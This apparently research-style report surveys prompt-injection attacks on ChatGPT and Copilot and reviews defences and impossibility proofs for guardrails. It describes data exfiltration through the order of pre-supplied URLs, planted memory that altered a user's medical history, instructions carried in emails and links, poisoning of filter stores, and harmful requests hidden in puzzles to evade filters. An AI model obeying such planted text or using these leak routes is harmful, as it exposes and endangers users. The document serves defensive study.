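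After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only in the exact form it had received, even when explicitly told to add something. This was sensible because in earlier attacks the assistant had written the stolen data into the address.

On September 26, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that left every address unaltered. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance, and the assistant leaked data through which ones it opened and in what order. A ban on altering addresses could not prevent this, because a choice among *n* possibilities can carry up to log₂ *n* bits of information. Even a choice between two fixed addresses can carry one bit, and repeated choices add up. OpenAI had assumed that an unaltered address could reveal nothing about the user.

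Radware found a similar gap in the rules for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after opening a connected account, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and open the account afterwards. A planted file could therefore store instructions that took effect in later conversations. In one demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the system.

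OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 81 days after the report. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the chat. This rule aims to keep ChatGPT from opening an attacker's address at all, whereas the earlier one restricted what it could do with the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) presents the company's safeguards as a defence against data theft through web addresses in general.

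OpenAI also describes a check called Safe Url, meant to limit the damage when an injection has already succeeded. It is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. The assistant then asks the user for permission or blocks the request.

Rehberger thinks Microsoft should adopt the public-index rule, but calls it "not a 100% fix" because small amounts of data can still leak. The rule would make large thefts harder, though. At the purchasing company, an attacker could then get one contract price but not the whole mailbox.

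### The class behind the instances

OpenAI's first patch fixed the specific flaw that Radware had reported, but ChatGPT's web requests could still reveal private data in other ways. The second patch blocked some of these. Both attacks were possible because the model followed instructions in an email, and neither patch stopped it from doing so.

Microsoft's flaws show the same pattern. Planted text steered the model in EchoLeak, in Rehberger's document flaw and in CoSnitch's attack on memory. In Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Copilot treated the contents of a link as the user's request. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, an approved Microsoft service (Teams and Bing, respectively) passed data to an unapproved server. After EchoLeak, Microsoft's developers could have learned from the Teams case what to look for, and could have found the Bing service by checking every approved domain for services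 that fetch outside addresses. They might still have missed the fonts in the preview pane, which Copilot did not have when EchoLeak was fixed.

The patches may still have helped. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak needed a click, and ZombieAgent could send only a little data with each request. When Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer Copilot a few months after it had worked, Copilot consistently blocked the document. Rehberger suspects that new guardrails and input filters were responsible. If so, the fix is probabilistic, and a differently worded document might get through. A handful of published attacks cannot show whether the products are becoming harder to break into overall, because researchers choose what to attack and publish mainly their successes.

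The companies that found the flaws, Aim Labs, Varonis and Radware, sell security products, which gives them a reason to make a flaw sound new and serious. Microsoft and OpenAI have the opposite incentive, but they confirmed and fixed the flaws, so the basic facts are more reliable than phrases such as "breakthrough".

### What vulnerability records show

Vulnerability records cover many more flaws than case reports do, but give hardly any detail. From October 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft published at least seven records with the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Two concern SearchLeak and Rehberger's document flaw. The others appear in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), with scores from 6.5 to 9.3.

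These records give the class of flaw, usually some form of injection, but omit the attack route. The description in the March 2026 record matches EchoLeak's word for word. A reader cannot tell whether someone had reopened EchoLeak, found a different instance of the same class, or found something that only sounds similar. The records show that Microsoft repeatedly had to fix information leaks in the same product, but a rising number of records could also mean that more people were looking for flaws.

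Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for flaws that exist only because a language model is involved. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components taken from huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and had 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five researchers independently classified each vulnerability, tracing how an attacker's input reached the point where it did damage, and settled disagreements by discussion.

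Only 41 of the 2,888 flaws, or 1.4%, needed the model as a step in the attack, and 2,772 were unrelated to LLMs. The other 75 were in LLM software but did not need the model. For example, an attacker could reach files outside a permitted folder through an ordinary web request. A company that counts every vulnerability in its AI software is therefore mostly counting conventional ones. The researchers left a flaw out of the 41 when the evidence was unclear, so the true number may be somewhat higher. An earlier collection gave a similar result, with 11 of 1,229 flaws needing the model.

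Ma and colleagues divided the 41 according to what the surrounding software did with the model's output.

| What the software did with the output | Flaws | Most that any repair system fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran it as program code or a formula | 20 | 15 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| Let it choose or control a tool | 7 | 2 |
| Displayed it, for example as a web page | 4 | 1 |
| Parsed it and passed it to another program | 3 | 3 |

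EchoLeak and SearchLeak would belong in the display category, and ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in the tool category. The study includes none of the four because it covered only open-source components, and ChatGPT and Copilot are hosted services whose code outsiders cannot inspect.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) had a critical severity score. This is probably connected to the large first category, since an attacker who can run code on a server can often take it over. The paper's abstract puts the critical share 15.5% above that of other flaws in LLM software and 30.3% above that of conventional ones, but its main text gives 28.8% and 35.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The critical share is higher than both comparison groups in either version, but neither set of figures is safe to quote as a precise gap. The 51.2% is also rough, because even if the 41 were a random sample, which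 they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 66%.

### A test of automated repair

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could repair the flaws. They combined five repair programs with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5), for a total of 20 configurations. Each received a description of the flaw but no hint of the solution. Two of the programs could handle only Python, so they attempted fewer flaws.

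The tests checked whether a patch fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published attack. For each flaw, the researchers started with the published attack and added variants that exploited the same cause. A patch passed only if the software still built, the original attack and every variant failed, and the normal functions still worked.

On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed the model and about 36.6% of other flaws in LLM software, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did badly on both groups, but the gap is still about 11 points without it. The best configuration, the program OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 53.7% of the flaws that needed the model and 56.0% of the others, a gap of only 2.3 points.

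The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points from conventional vulnerabilities, but this is much weaker evidence. The figure for conventional vulnerabilities matches the average of seven published results, six of which come from SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary software problems that need not be security flaws.

A statistical analysis partly supports the main gap. The odds of a successful repair were about 42% lower for flaws that needed the model, and this held when the researchers adjusted separately for the repair program, programming language, severity or year. When they adjusted for all these factors together, the difference shrank to about 22%, with no confidence interval reported, so the gap might partly reflect other differences between the two groups. The human developers' patches offer some independent support, as they changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that needed the model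 and 14 for the others.

Ma and colleagues write that 72.3% of generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, but their counts show that this is a share of the failed patches (339 of 469). With the 201 successful patches included, the share is about half. Of the 339, 120 stopped the attack but broke something that users needed. The other 219, about a third of all the patches, kept the software working but left at least one version of the attack open. These failures are more dangerous, because a developer who checked only that the product still worked would have released them.

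In LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, a model could write a database query that created files on the server. A repair system blocked queries containing certain words, but this also rejected harmless queries that used them. The human developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action, however the query was worded. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, a repair system removed unsafe web code from messages on their usual path but missed messages that were already formatted, which took another path. The developers instead cleaned every message when it was displayed, whichever path it had taken.

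Microsoft's filters had similar problems. The link filter in EchoLeak recognised only one way of writing a link, and the filter in SearchLeak ran after the browser had acted. In all these cases, a safeguard at the last point before the damage would have covered routes its developers had not thought of. For the purchasing company, a restriction on where the chat window can send requests is therefore likely to stay effective longer than a filter for suspicious wording, provided none of the approved services forwards requests elsewhere.

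### Flaws that leave no record

Published reports cover only the flaws that someone looked for, found and disclosed. Popular products attract more researchers, and bounties direct attention to flaws that pay well, which may be partly why so many in the study are critical. A company's private assistant may have the same weaknesses without anyone outside ever testing it. Failures without an attacker are even rarer in these databases, since an answer based on an outdated price list would not normally receive a CVE number, however much money it cost the company.

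Outsiders also depend on what the maker of a hosted service chooses to publish. Microsoft says it publishes records of such flaws for transparency, since customers have nothing to install. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without announcing it, and the public might never have learned of the flaw if Radware had not written about it.

Similar caution applies to the lack of known criminal use. Microsoft can search its own logs, so its statement about EchoLeak is some evidence. But according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, which Rehberger quotes, changes to Copilot's memory leave no entries in the audit log that companies use. A company whose assistant had received planted instructions might have no record of when it happened.

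The repair study is limited as evidence about vendors' patches. It tested AI systems on open-source code, where the programmer can change only the code, while Microsoft can also retrain a filter, rewrite the system prompt, restrict permissions and watch how the change affects real users. The tests replayed fixed harmful outputs instead of running live models, so they measured whether the surrounding software could withstand a misled model, not whether a patch made the model harder to mislead.

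The study also cannot show how often human developers leave part of a flaw open, because Ma and colleagues kept an attack variant only if the official patch blocked it. They would have discarded any variant that the developers had missed.

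## Experiments on defences that meet unfamiliar attacks

Unlike case reports, controlled experiments also record the attacks that fail. Researchers build or train a defence on some attacks, withhold others, and count how many of the withheld attacks get through. But they can only withhold attacks they already have, so these attacks are new only to the defence.

### Safety training once documents are added

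An assistant's first defence is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Most safety research tests that training on questions without documents, so a prompt full of retrieved passages is an unfamiliar condition even when nobody has tampered with the passages.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. Each model answered each question once from its own knowledge and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs than without them. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

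Dangerous information in the Wikipedia paragraphs accounts for little of the rise in unsafe answers. Only 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. When the whole set was safe, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, and these cases made up 82% of its unsafe answers. In a sample that the researchers read, the model sometimes put harmless information from the documents to harmful use, and sometimes added dangerous information that was not in them, despite an instruction to use only the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse.

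Not every model reacted this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 0.7% with safe documents. Gemma-7B also looked safe, but partly because it did the task poorly, refusing to answer 22% of harmless questions when given documents.

The comparison changed two things at once, because the prompts with documents also carried a different instruction. *RAG-Safety-Bench* separated the possible causes by giving five small open models the same harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with random harmless documents, with on-topic documents that lacked the answer, and with documents that included it. The earlier result held only in part. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly from a low level, and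 only Qwen's rose clearly. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer.

The two studies used different model versions, questions and judges, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The newer study's three automatic judges showed only moderate to substantial agreement, and its results come from a single run. Still, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with on-topic ones, so a safety score measured without documents would have misled a buyer about its safety with them.

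Testing a model without retrieval can also mislead by overstating the risk. An and colleagues found that prompts optimised to break a model without documents mostly failed once retrieval was switched on. The purchasing company would therefore have to test its assistant with its own documents in place. The experiments cover only users who ask for something harmful, so they do not show how the assistant treats a stranger's instructions in an email.

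### Filters that look up past attacks

A guardrail with fixed training has a similar problem, because its training covers only the attacks known at the time. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter from Meta that avoids some of the delay. The filter is itself a small retrieval-augmented application, with a store of example prompts, each with a label (safe or unsafe) and a short explanation. When a new prompt arrives, the filter retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and a language model compares the prompt with all four to classify it. To cover a new attack, a developer adds examples to the store without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues say this takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

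The researchers measured the filter with a score that reaches 1 when every unsafe prompt ranks above every safe one. On prompts from the same collection as its stored examples, the filter scored 1. On an outside collection with nothing similar in the store, it scored 0.229. After they added 1,691 examples to the store, drawn from this outside collection and one other, the score rose to 0.791 without retraining.

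The first score was low because a retriever returns the nearest examples even when they are far from the prompt. The language model then receives four comparisons that have little to do with the prompt and has to rely on its training. This matters less when the prompts are more familiar. On a second outside collection, which probably resembled the training data, the filter scored 0.917 before anyone added examples.

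The new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts, so 0.791 measures performance on the kinds of prompt defenders have already seen. Simple disguises lowered the average to 0.677, and one lowered it to 0.318 even with the full store.

In another test, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the store. The filter then blocked 99.5% of the safe prompts it had previously allowed, but it allowed only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts it had previously blocked. An update can therefore make this filter stricter much more easily than more lenient. If someone at the purchasing company labelled a genuine supplier's email as an attack, similar emails might stop getting through.

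All these tests used requests for images. Planted instructions may be harder to catch, because they can look like ordinary business text, as the EchoLeak email did. The nearest neighbours of such an email in a store of examples would probably be harmless office emails. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four injection defences on text planted in an assistant's memory, and each caught far fewer attacks when the text lacked explicit signs of an injection.

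Later designs try to store something more general than the wording of past attacks. In Choi, Yang and colleagues' *Membrane* (2026), each stored entry describes a strategy for attacking a model, the conditions for blocking it, and the conditions for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. The researchers tested the filter on six methods of jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its training forbids. For each method, they filled the store with examples of the other five, then tested the filter on the one they had left out.

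With the store frozen, between 13% and 47% of the withheld attacks got through on a benchmark of harmful questions, and between 28% and 74% got through on a benchmark of harmful tasks for assistants with tools. When the researchers let the filter update its store after each decision, it improved on 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark. For the hardest combination, an attack that relies on persuasion, the share that got through fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but the share of harmless tasks the filter refused there rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

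This is real progress against attacks that come in large numbers, but it would help less against a single well-aimed email. By the end of the hardest test, the filter had processed up to 176 examples of the same method, but it had only the frozen store to use against the first one. The filter also had help that a company might lack, since a second model reviewed every decision and each attack came paired with a harmless counterpart.

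A store that updates itself gives attackers something new to corrupt. When false entries made up 20% of Membrane's store, attacks succeeded barely more often. But an attacker with direct access to the store could raise refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 32.1%. Giving unvetted entries less weight removed the effect. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knew the filter's instructions.

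### Training on too few kinds of attack

Model makers can also use adversarial training, which means training the model itself on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A second model often writes the attacks. If that model is rewarded for each success, it tends to repeat what worked before, so the training set grows without becoming more varied.

More training of this kind may not help against a different attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, cite an experiment in which the added attacks clustered around two templates. After the extra training, the success rate of an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. That rise is too small to prove that the training did harm, but it is better evidence that training on thousands of variations of two templates need not protect a model against other kinds of attack.

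In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many defences fail against unfamiliar attacks because they check whether text resembles a known injection. An attacker can avoid that resemblance by changing the wording and keeping the goal. The researchers tested seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With fixed attacks on one small Qwen model, the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence averaged 21.7%. The average rose to 41.8% when attackers revised the text after each failure.

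That gap probably overstates the effect of adapting. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones cost more to run, so the researchers used only 40 cases, selected as vulnerable. Part of the increase may come from these easier cases. Still, other work also suggests that adapting helps attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report that most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and injections failed once attackers adapted to them. They also cite tests with the red-teaming system ASPIRE, in which none of three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

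Anthropic came across a gap of this type while training a model. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, the text returned when an assistant runs a search or opens a file. Versions saved early in training then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat.

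At the purchasing company, the assistant might find a supplier's email through a search, or the officer might paste the same email into the chat and ask for a summary. A test that used only the search would have shown an improvement. Panthi and colleagues found that models often confuse pasted text with the user's own words even when nobody is attacking, which may be why pasted text is difficult to handle. The account concerns early snapshots, so it does not show that the released model has the weakness.

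Training against a broader range of attacks seems to work better. He et al. built ReTA, a defence in which the automated attacker used in training earns an extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks did not cover. They also changed what the model learns to check before each action. It checks whether the action follows from the user's request, which stays the same however an attacker words the email. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on another. The same team designed the defence and ran the tests, so an independent attacker might do better.

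Recent commercial models are also much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a wider test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none broke more than 6.2% of the scenarios. These results show that at least some trained defences are useful. However, an attacker can send the purchasing company many emails and needs only one to work, so a rate of 2% may still be too high for an assistant that can change bank details.

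### How far a few examples go

Some of the best evidence that a patch can cover more than the reported instance comes from a jailbreak experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a filter one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote many imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful goals, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and ordinary questions.

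Attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The researchers also tried altered versions that the filter had never seen, such as ones that hid the request in a different code from the original. These succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. The filter refused only slightly more ordinary questions than before.

Results depended heavily on how defenders used the examples. Rules that matched text patterns blocked the original strategies well but lost more of their effect on the altered versions. The word-blocking filter in the LlamaIndex repair had a similar weakness. A method that retrieved the five most similar attacks for comparison, much as Class-RAG does, kept more of its effect on altered versions than the pattern rules, but retraining on imitations worked best.

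These results suggest that OpenAI or Microsoft could learn a lot from one reported attack by generating variants before an attacker does. They do not show that a filter can block a new class of attack, since every altered version used a strategy with an example in the training set. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could identify a successful attack afterwards, which would be hard if the only effect was a wrong bank account number in an otherwise normal answer.

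In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested filters over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a filter every week on its own past decisions, its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3%, and it blocked one harmless request in a thousand. The retraining needed no human labels after the first month.

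The weekly updates worked because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones. A filter that learns from its own decisions cannot learn from an attack it labels harmless, and Piet and colleagues report that the method fails on completely novel attacks. They therefore added a check that does not rely on similarity to earlier attacks. It combines the suspicious part of a prompt with questions that a model should refuse, then tests whether the model answers them. This check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it found some attacks that the other filter missed. It is better suited to flagging prompts for manual review than to blocking them automatically. The data are from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the filter, so present-day attacks could change faster.

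Anthropic has since adopted rapid response in the safeguards for some of its models. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the examples a rapid-response filter learns from, which can make it block harmless requests or miss real attacks.

### Designs that limit what planted text can do

The defences described so far all try to recognise an attack or make the model better at resisting one. Other designs assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, so they restrict what can happen next, in line with the NCSC's advice to limit the impact.

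CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates control from data. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each action. As He and colleagues explain, designs of this type plan before the task begins, so untrusted text cannot redirect the task.

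Suppose the purchasing officer asks the assistant to find the agreed pump price and email it to a manager. The planner writes a program that searches for the contract, extracts the price and sends it to the manager. One of the emails returned by the search contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. This may completely mislead the model that reads the email, but that model can only fill in the price. The program has no step for forwarding the mailbox, and the email cannot add one. If the program requires the price to be a number, the software will reject anything else.

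CaMeL guarantees that planted text cannot determine the assistant's actions, whatever its wording. Damianakis and Psounis say that CaMeL resists injected text "by construction", so rewriting the text cannot test it. But the extracted values can still be false. If the email gives a false price, the program will send that price to the manager. The company could add a rule against using bank details from an email, but somebody would have to think of that rule first.

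The guarantee also depends on the request coming from the user. In Reprompt, a link supplied the request, and a planner that accepted it would have written the attacker's program. The officer could cause the same problem by pasting the supplier's email into the chat, because the planner would then read the planted instructions. The rules also have to cover the chat window. If the reading model's text contained private data and the window displayed it without a check, it could still cause a leak like EchoLeak's.

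Planning in advance makes some tasks impossible. For example, the officer could not ask the assistant to do whatever the supplier's latest email requests, because the planner would have to read the email to know the steps. He et al. left these designs out of their comparison because comparing them reliably requires tasks in which both security and usefulness depend on untrusted text.

Damianakis and Psounis tested three other defences that restrict the system around the model: Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. With these defences, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the assistant completed fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. This is only a rough guide to CaMeL, which works differently and could reduce task completion by more or less. The researchers also replayed injections that had worked on the unprotected assistant, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. They did not adapt the injections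 to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

Researchers also published a set of simpler design patterns in 2025. Each makes the application somewhat less flexible so that planted text has less to influence. The table shows four of them.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text cannot do | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Influence the choice of action | Answers that the model writes from documents |
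| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents | Add an action to the list | Changing course because of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as a number | Affect how the model reads another document | Conclusions that need several full documents at once |
| Dual model | One model reads documents without tools, and another directs the tools without seeing the text | Give instructions to the model that directs the tools | Flexible decisions based on the text |

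Map-reduce would suit the purchasing company when it compares bids. A separate model call would read each bid and return a price, and ordinary software would sort the prices. A bidder could still lie about its own price but could not make the model misread a competitor's. This protection would be lost if the developers had each call return a free-text summary and passed the summaries to another model, because the summaries could contain planted instructions.

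The plan-then-execute pattern has a different gap. A planted passage cannot add an email to the plan, but it may change the wording of an email already in the plan. The builders have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. How much a pattern limits the application also depends on the work it is used for. The company could estimate this by reviewing a week of real requests and counting those the pattern would rule out.

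Certified retrieval protects the answer itself. The application gives each retrieved passage to the model separately, so a planted passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. It then combines the answers by a fixed rule, which in the simplest version gives each passage one vote.

Suppose the leading answer would have *n*₁ votes without an attack and the runner-up *n*₂. An attacker who replaces *m* of the passages can at worst move *m* votes from the leader to the runner-up. The leading answer therefore stays ahead if *n*₁ − *m* > *n*₂ + *m*, that is, if its lead, *n*₁ − *n*₂, is greater than 2*m*. If seven of ten passages give the current pump price, two give last year's and one gives neither, the lead is five votes. If an attacker replaces two passages, the correct price still wins, at worst by five votes to four, but replacing three could defeat it.

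This guarantee holds even for new wording, because it depends only on how many passages the attacker controls. It fails if the attacker controls more passages than the builders assumed. One long email about pump prices, built like the one in EchoLeak, could fill several of the ten places. The builders could allow only one passage per author, but they would need a reliable record of who wrote each passage. The calculation also assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same passage.

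The method works best for facts that many documents repeat. A contract price may appear in only one document, so the correct answer gets one vote and no useful lead over wrong answers. If one chunk contains the price and another its expiry date, no single passage supports the full answer. The application also has to run the model ten times instead of once. And if most of the passages come from last year's price list, the wrong price will win the vote.

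The vote also leaves planted passages in the store, where they can affect answers to later questions. Xu and colleagues find that most defences for retrieval-augmented applications act at similarly late stages, and that few control what enters the store.

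## What can be proved about closing every flaw

An experiment can show that a defence stopped the attacks someone tried, but not that every other attack would fail. Some researchers have looked for proofs, either that a defence must leave some flaws open or that enough testing and repair will eventually close them all. Each proof rests on assumptions that a real assistant may not meet.

### Why the NCSC doubts there is a cure

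In December 2025, David C set out the National Cyber Security Centre's case that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Database injection can be, because a database treats commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference.

A language model does not itself distinguish instructions from data. Labels, training and filters are all attempts to add that distinction. David C concludes that builders can reduce the likelihood and impact of injection but may never remove the risk.

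The premises are facts about how databases and current models work, but the conclusion is an engineering judgement. David C words it as one, writing that it is "very possible" that injection will never be totally mitigated. That conclusion could turn out wrong if someone builds a model that enforces the separation, or if a model of the current type learns to tell sources apart so reliably that attacks stop working in practice, even though nothing in its design guarantees this.

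Much of the practical advice holds either way. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the purchasing company's assistant would lose access to the mailbox while it read a stranger's email, because the stranger has no access to it. David C suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

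### An attempt to turn the judgement into a theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove what David C only judged likely. They considered models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way and decide internally whether to refuse a request or use a tool.

Pant and colleagues first ask how well anyone could tell from the model's internal numbers where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. A word has the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so the distributions overlap and some error is unavoidable. Untrusted text also influences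 the part of the model that makes decisions. Finally, people can reword or encode a message in endless ways, but training covers only finitely many. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

This argument is weaker than it sounds. The point about finite training applies to anything learned from examples, and it shows only that a failure is possible. The last step of the proof infers "fails" from "cannot guarantee", which does not follow. The theorem also requires the model's decisions to stay the same when someone rewords the same content. That is not quite resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would meet the requirement. In the researchers' own test, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques.

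The theorem does not cover applications in which separate software authorises actions, as in CaMeL, or models designed to keep the two kinds of text apart. Pant and colleagues call for such models and name ASIDE, a method by Zverev and colleagues that rotates embeddings, as an early example. About one planted instruction in twenty still worked against ASIDE, so a model can fall outside the theorem and still be open to attack.

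### Vassilev's incompleteness result

NIST makes the broader claim that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. In June 2026, it announced the journal version of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) as proof. The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

Vassilev assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts. The last assumption is easy to justify, because a forbidden prompt can be lengthened indefinitely if adding harmless words leaves it forbidden. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it.

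The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits," where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a fixed large number. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for all but finitely many of them.

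A program could search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. The only part of the program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. For *n* = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 50,000 bits, the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. But if a program this short ever output *x*, the statement that the checker had just accepted would be false. The search can therefore never finish, which means the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

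The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and applying it to guardrails is Vassilev's interpretation. A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, not how short a program could output it, and the proof does not produce a forbidden prompt that gets through. The theorem would apply even to a filter that stopped every attack by blocking everything. As written, the search program also has to recognise forbidden prompts, which is what the guardrail is supposed to do.

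Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length and so have a finite number of forbidden prompts. In one case of its proof, short programs can output all of these prompts. The statement is then false for every prompt, and the checker fails to prove it only for that reason, so the failure gives a defender no information about attacks. Vassilev's practical observation that current models accept such long prompts that nobody could test them all is more persuasive.

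The proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack. According to NIST, Vassilev advises continually searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, while preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible whether or not the theorem covers real guardrails.

### What a filter can enforce exactly

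In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any finite string of text. A perfect filter for it would stop all the outputs that a policy forbids and let all the others through. They show that such a filter can exist when the policy is decidable, and only then. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine in finite time whether an output breaks it.

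One direction is simple, since a program that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other, suppose a perfect filter exists. To determine whether a given output is forbidden, a program can try prompts one after another until one yields that output, then check the filter's result, so the policy can be decided using the filter.

A filter can always determine whether an output contains a phrase from a fixed list, but no filter can determine for every program whether it would ever take a harmful action. Doing so would also make it possible to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. If a policy bans programs that would ever take a harmful action, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

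Real assistants limit the length of their answers, so they have finitely many possible outputs. A perfect filter therefore exists in principle as a very long list, though possibly nobody knows how to write it. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use, so an imperfect filter could still make very few mistakes.

Actions are easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues show that monitoring software can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided it sees every action and can stop each one in time. The purchasing company could enforce "never change bank details" this way, but not "never state a wrong price", because the harm of a wrong price lies in what the answer means.

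*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot do all three of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space with a border between safe and unsafe. If a filter's rewrites change smoothly as the prompts do, and it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave some point on the border unchanged. The proof has been checked by computer. It does not cover classifiers that simply block what they flag, and many guardrails are of that type.

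In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) constructed models that no fast filter can protect. An attacker hides a harmful request in a mathematical puzzle that takes a long time to solve. The model has enough time to solve it, but a much faster filter doesn't and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on a cryptographic assumption and on a model built for the purpose, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. The difference in computing effort is realistic, however, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would defeat much of its purpose.

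### Defences that keep improving

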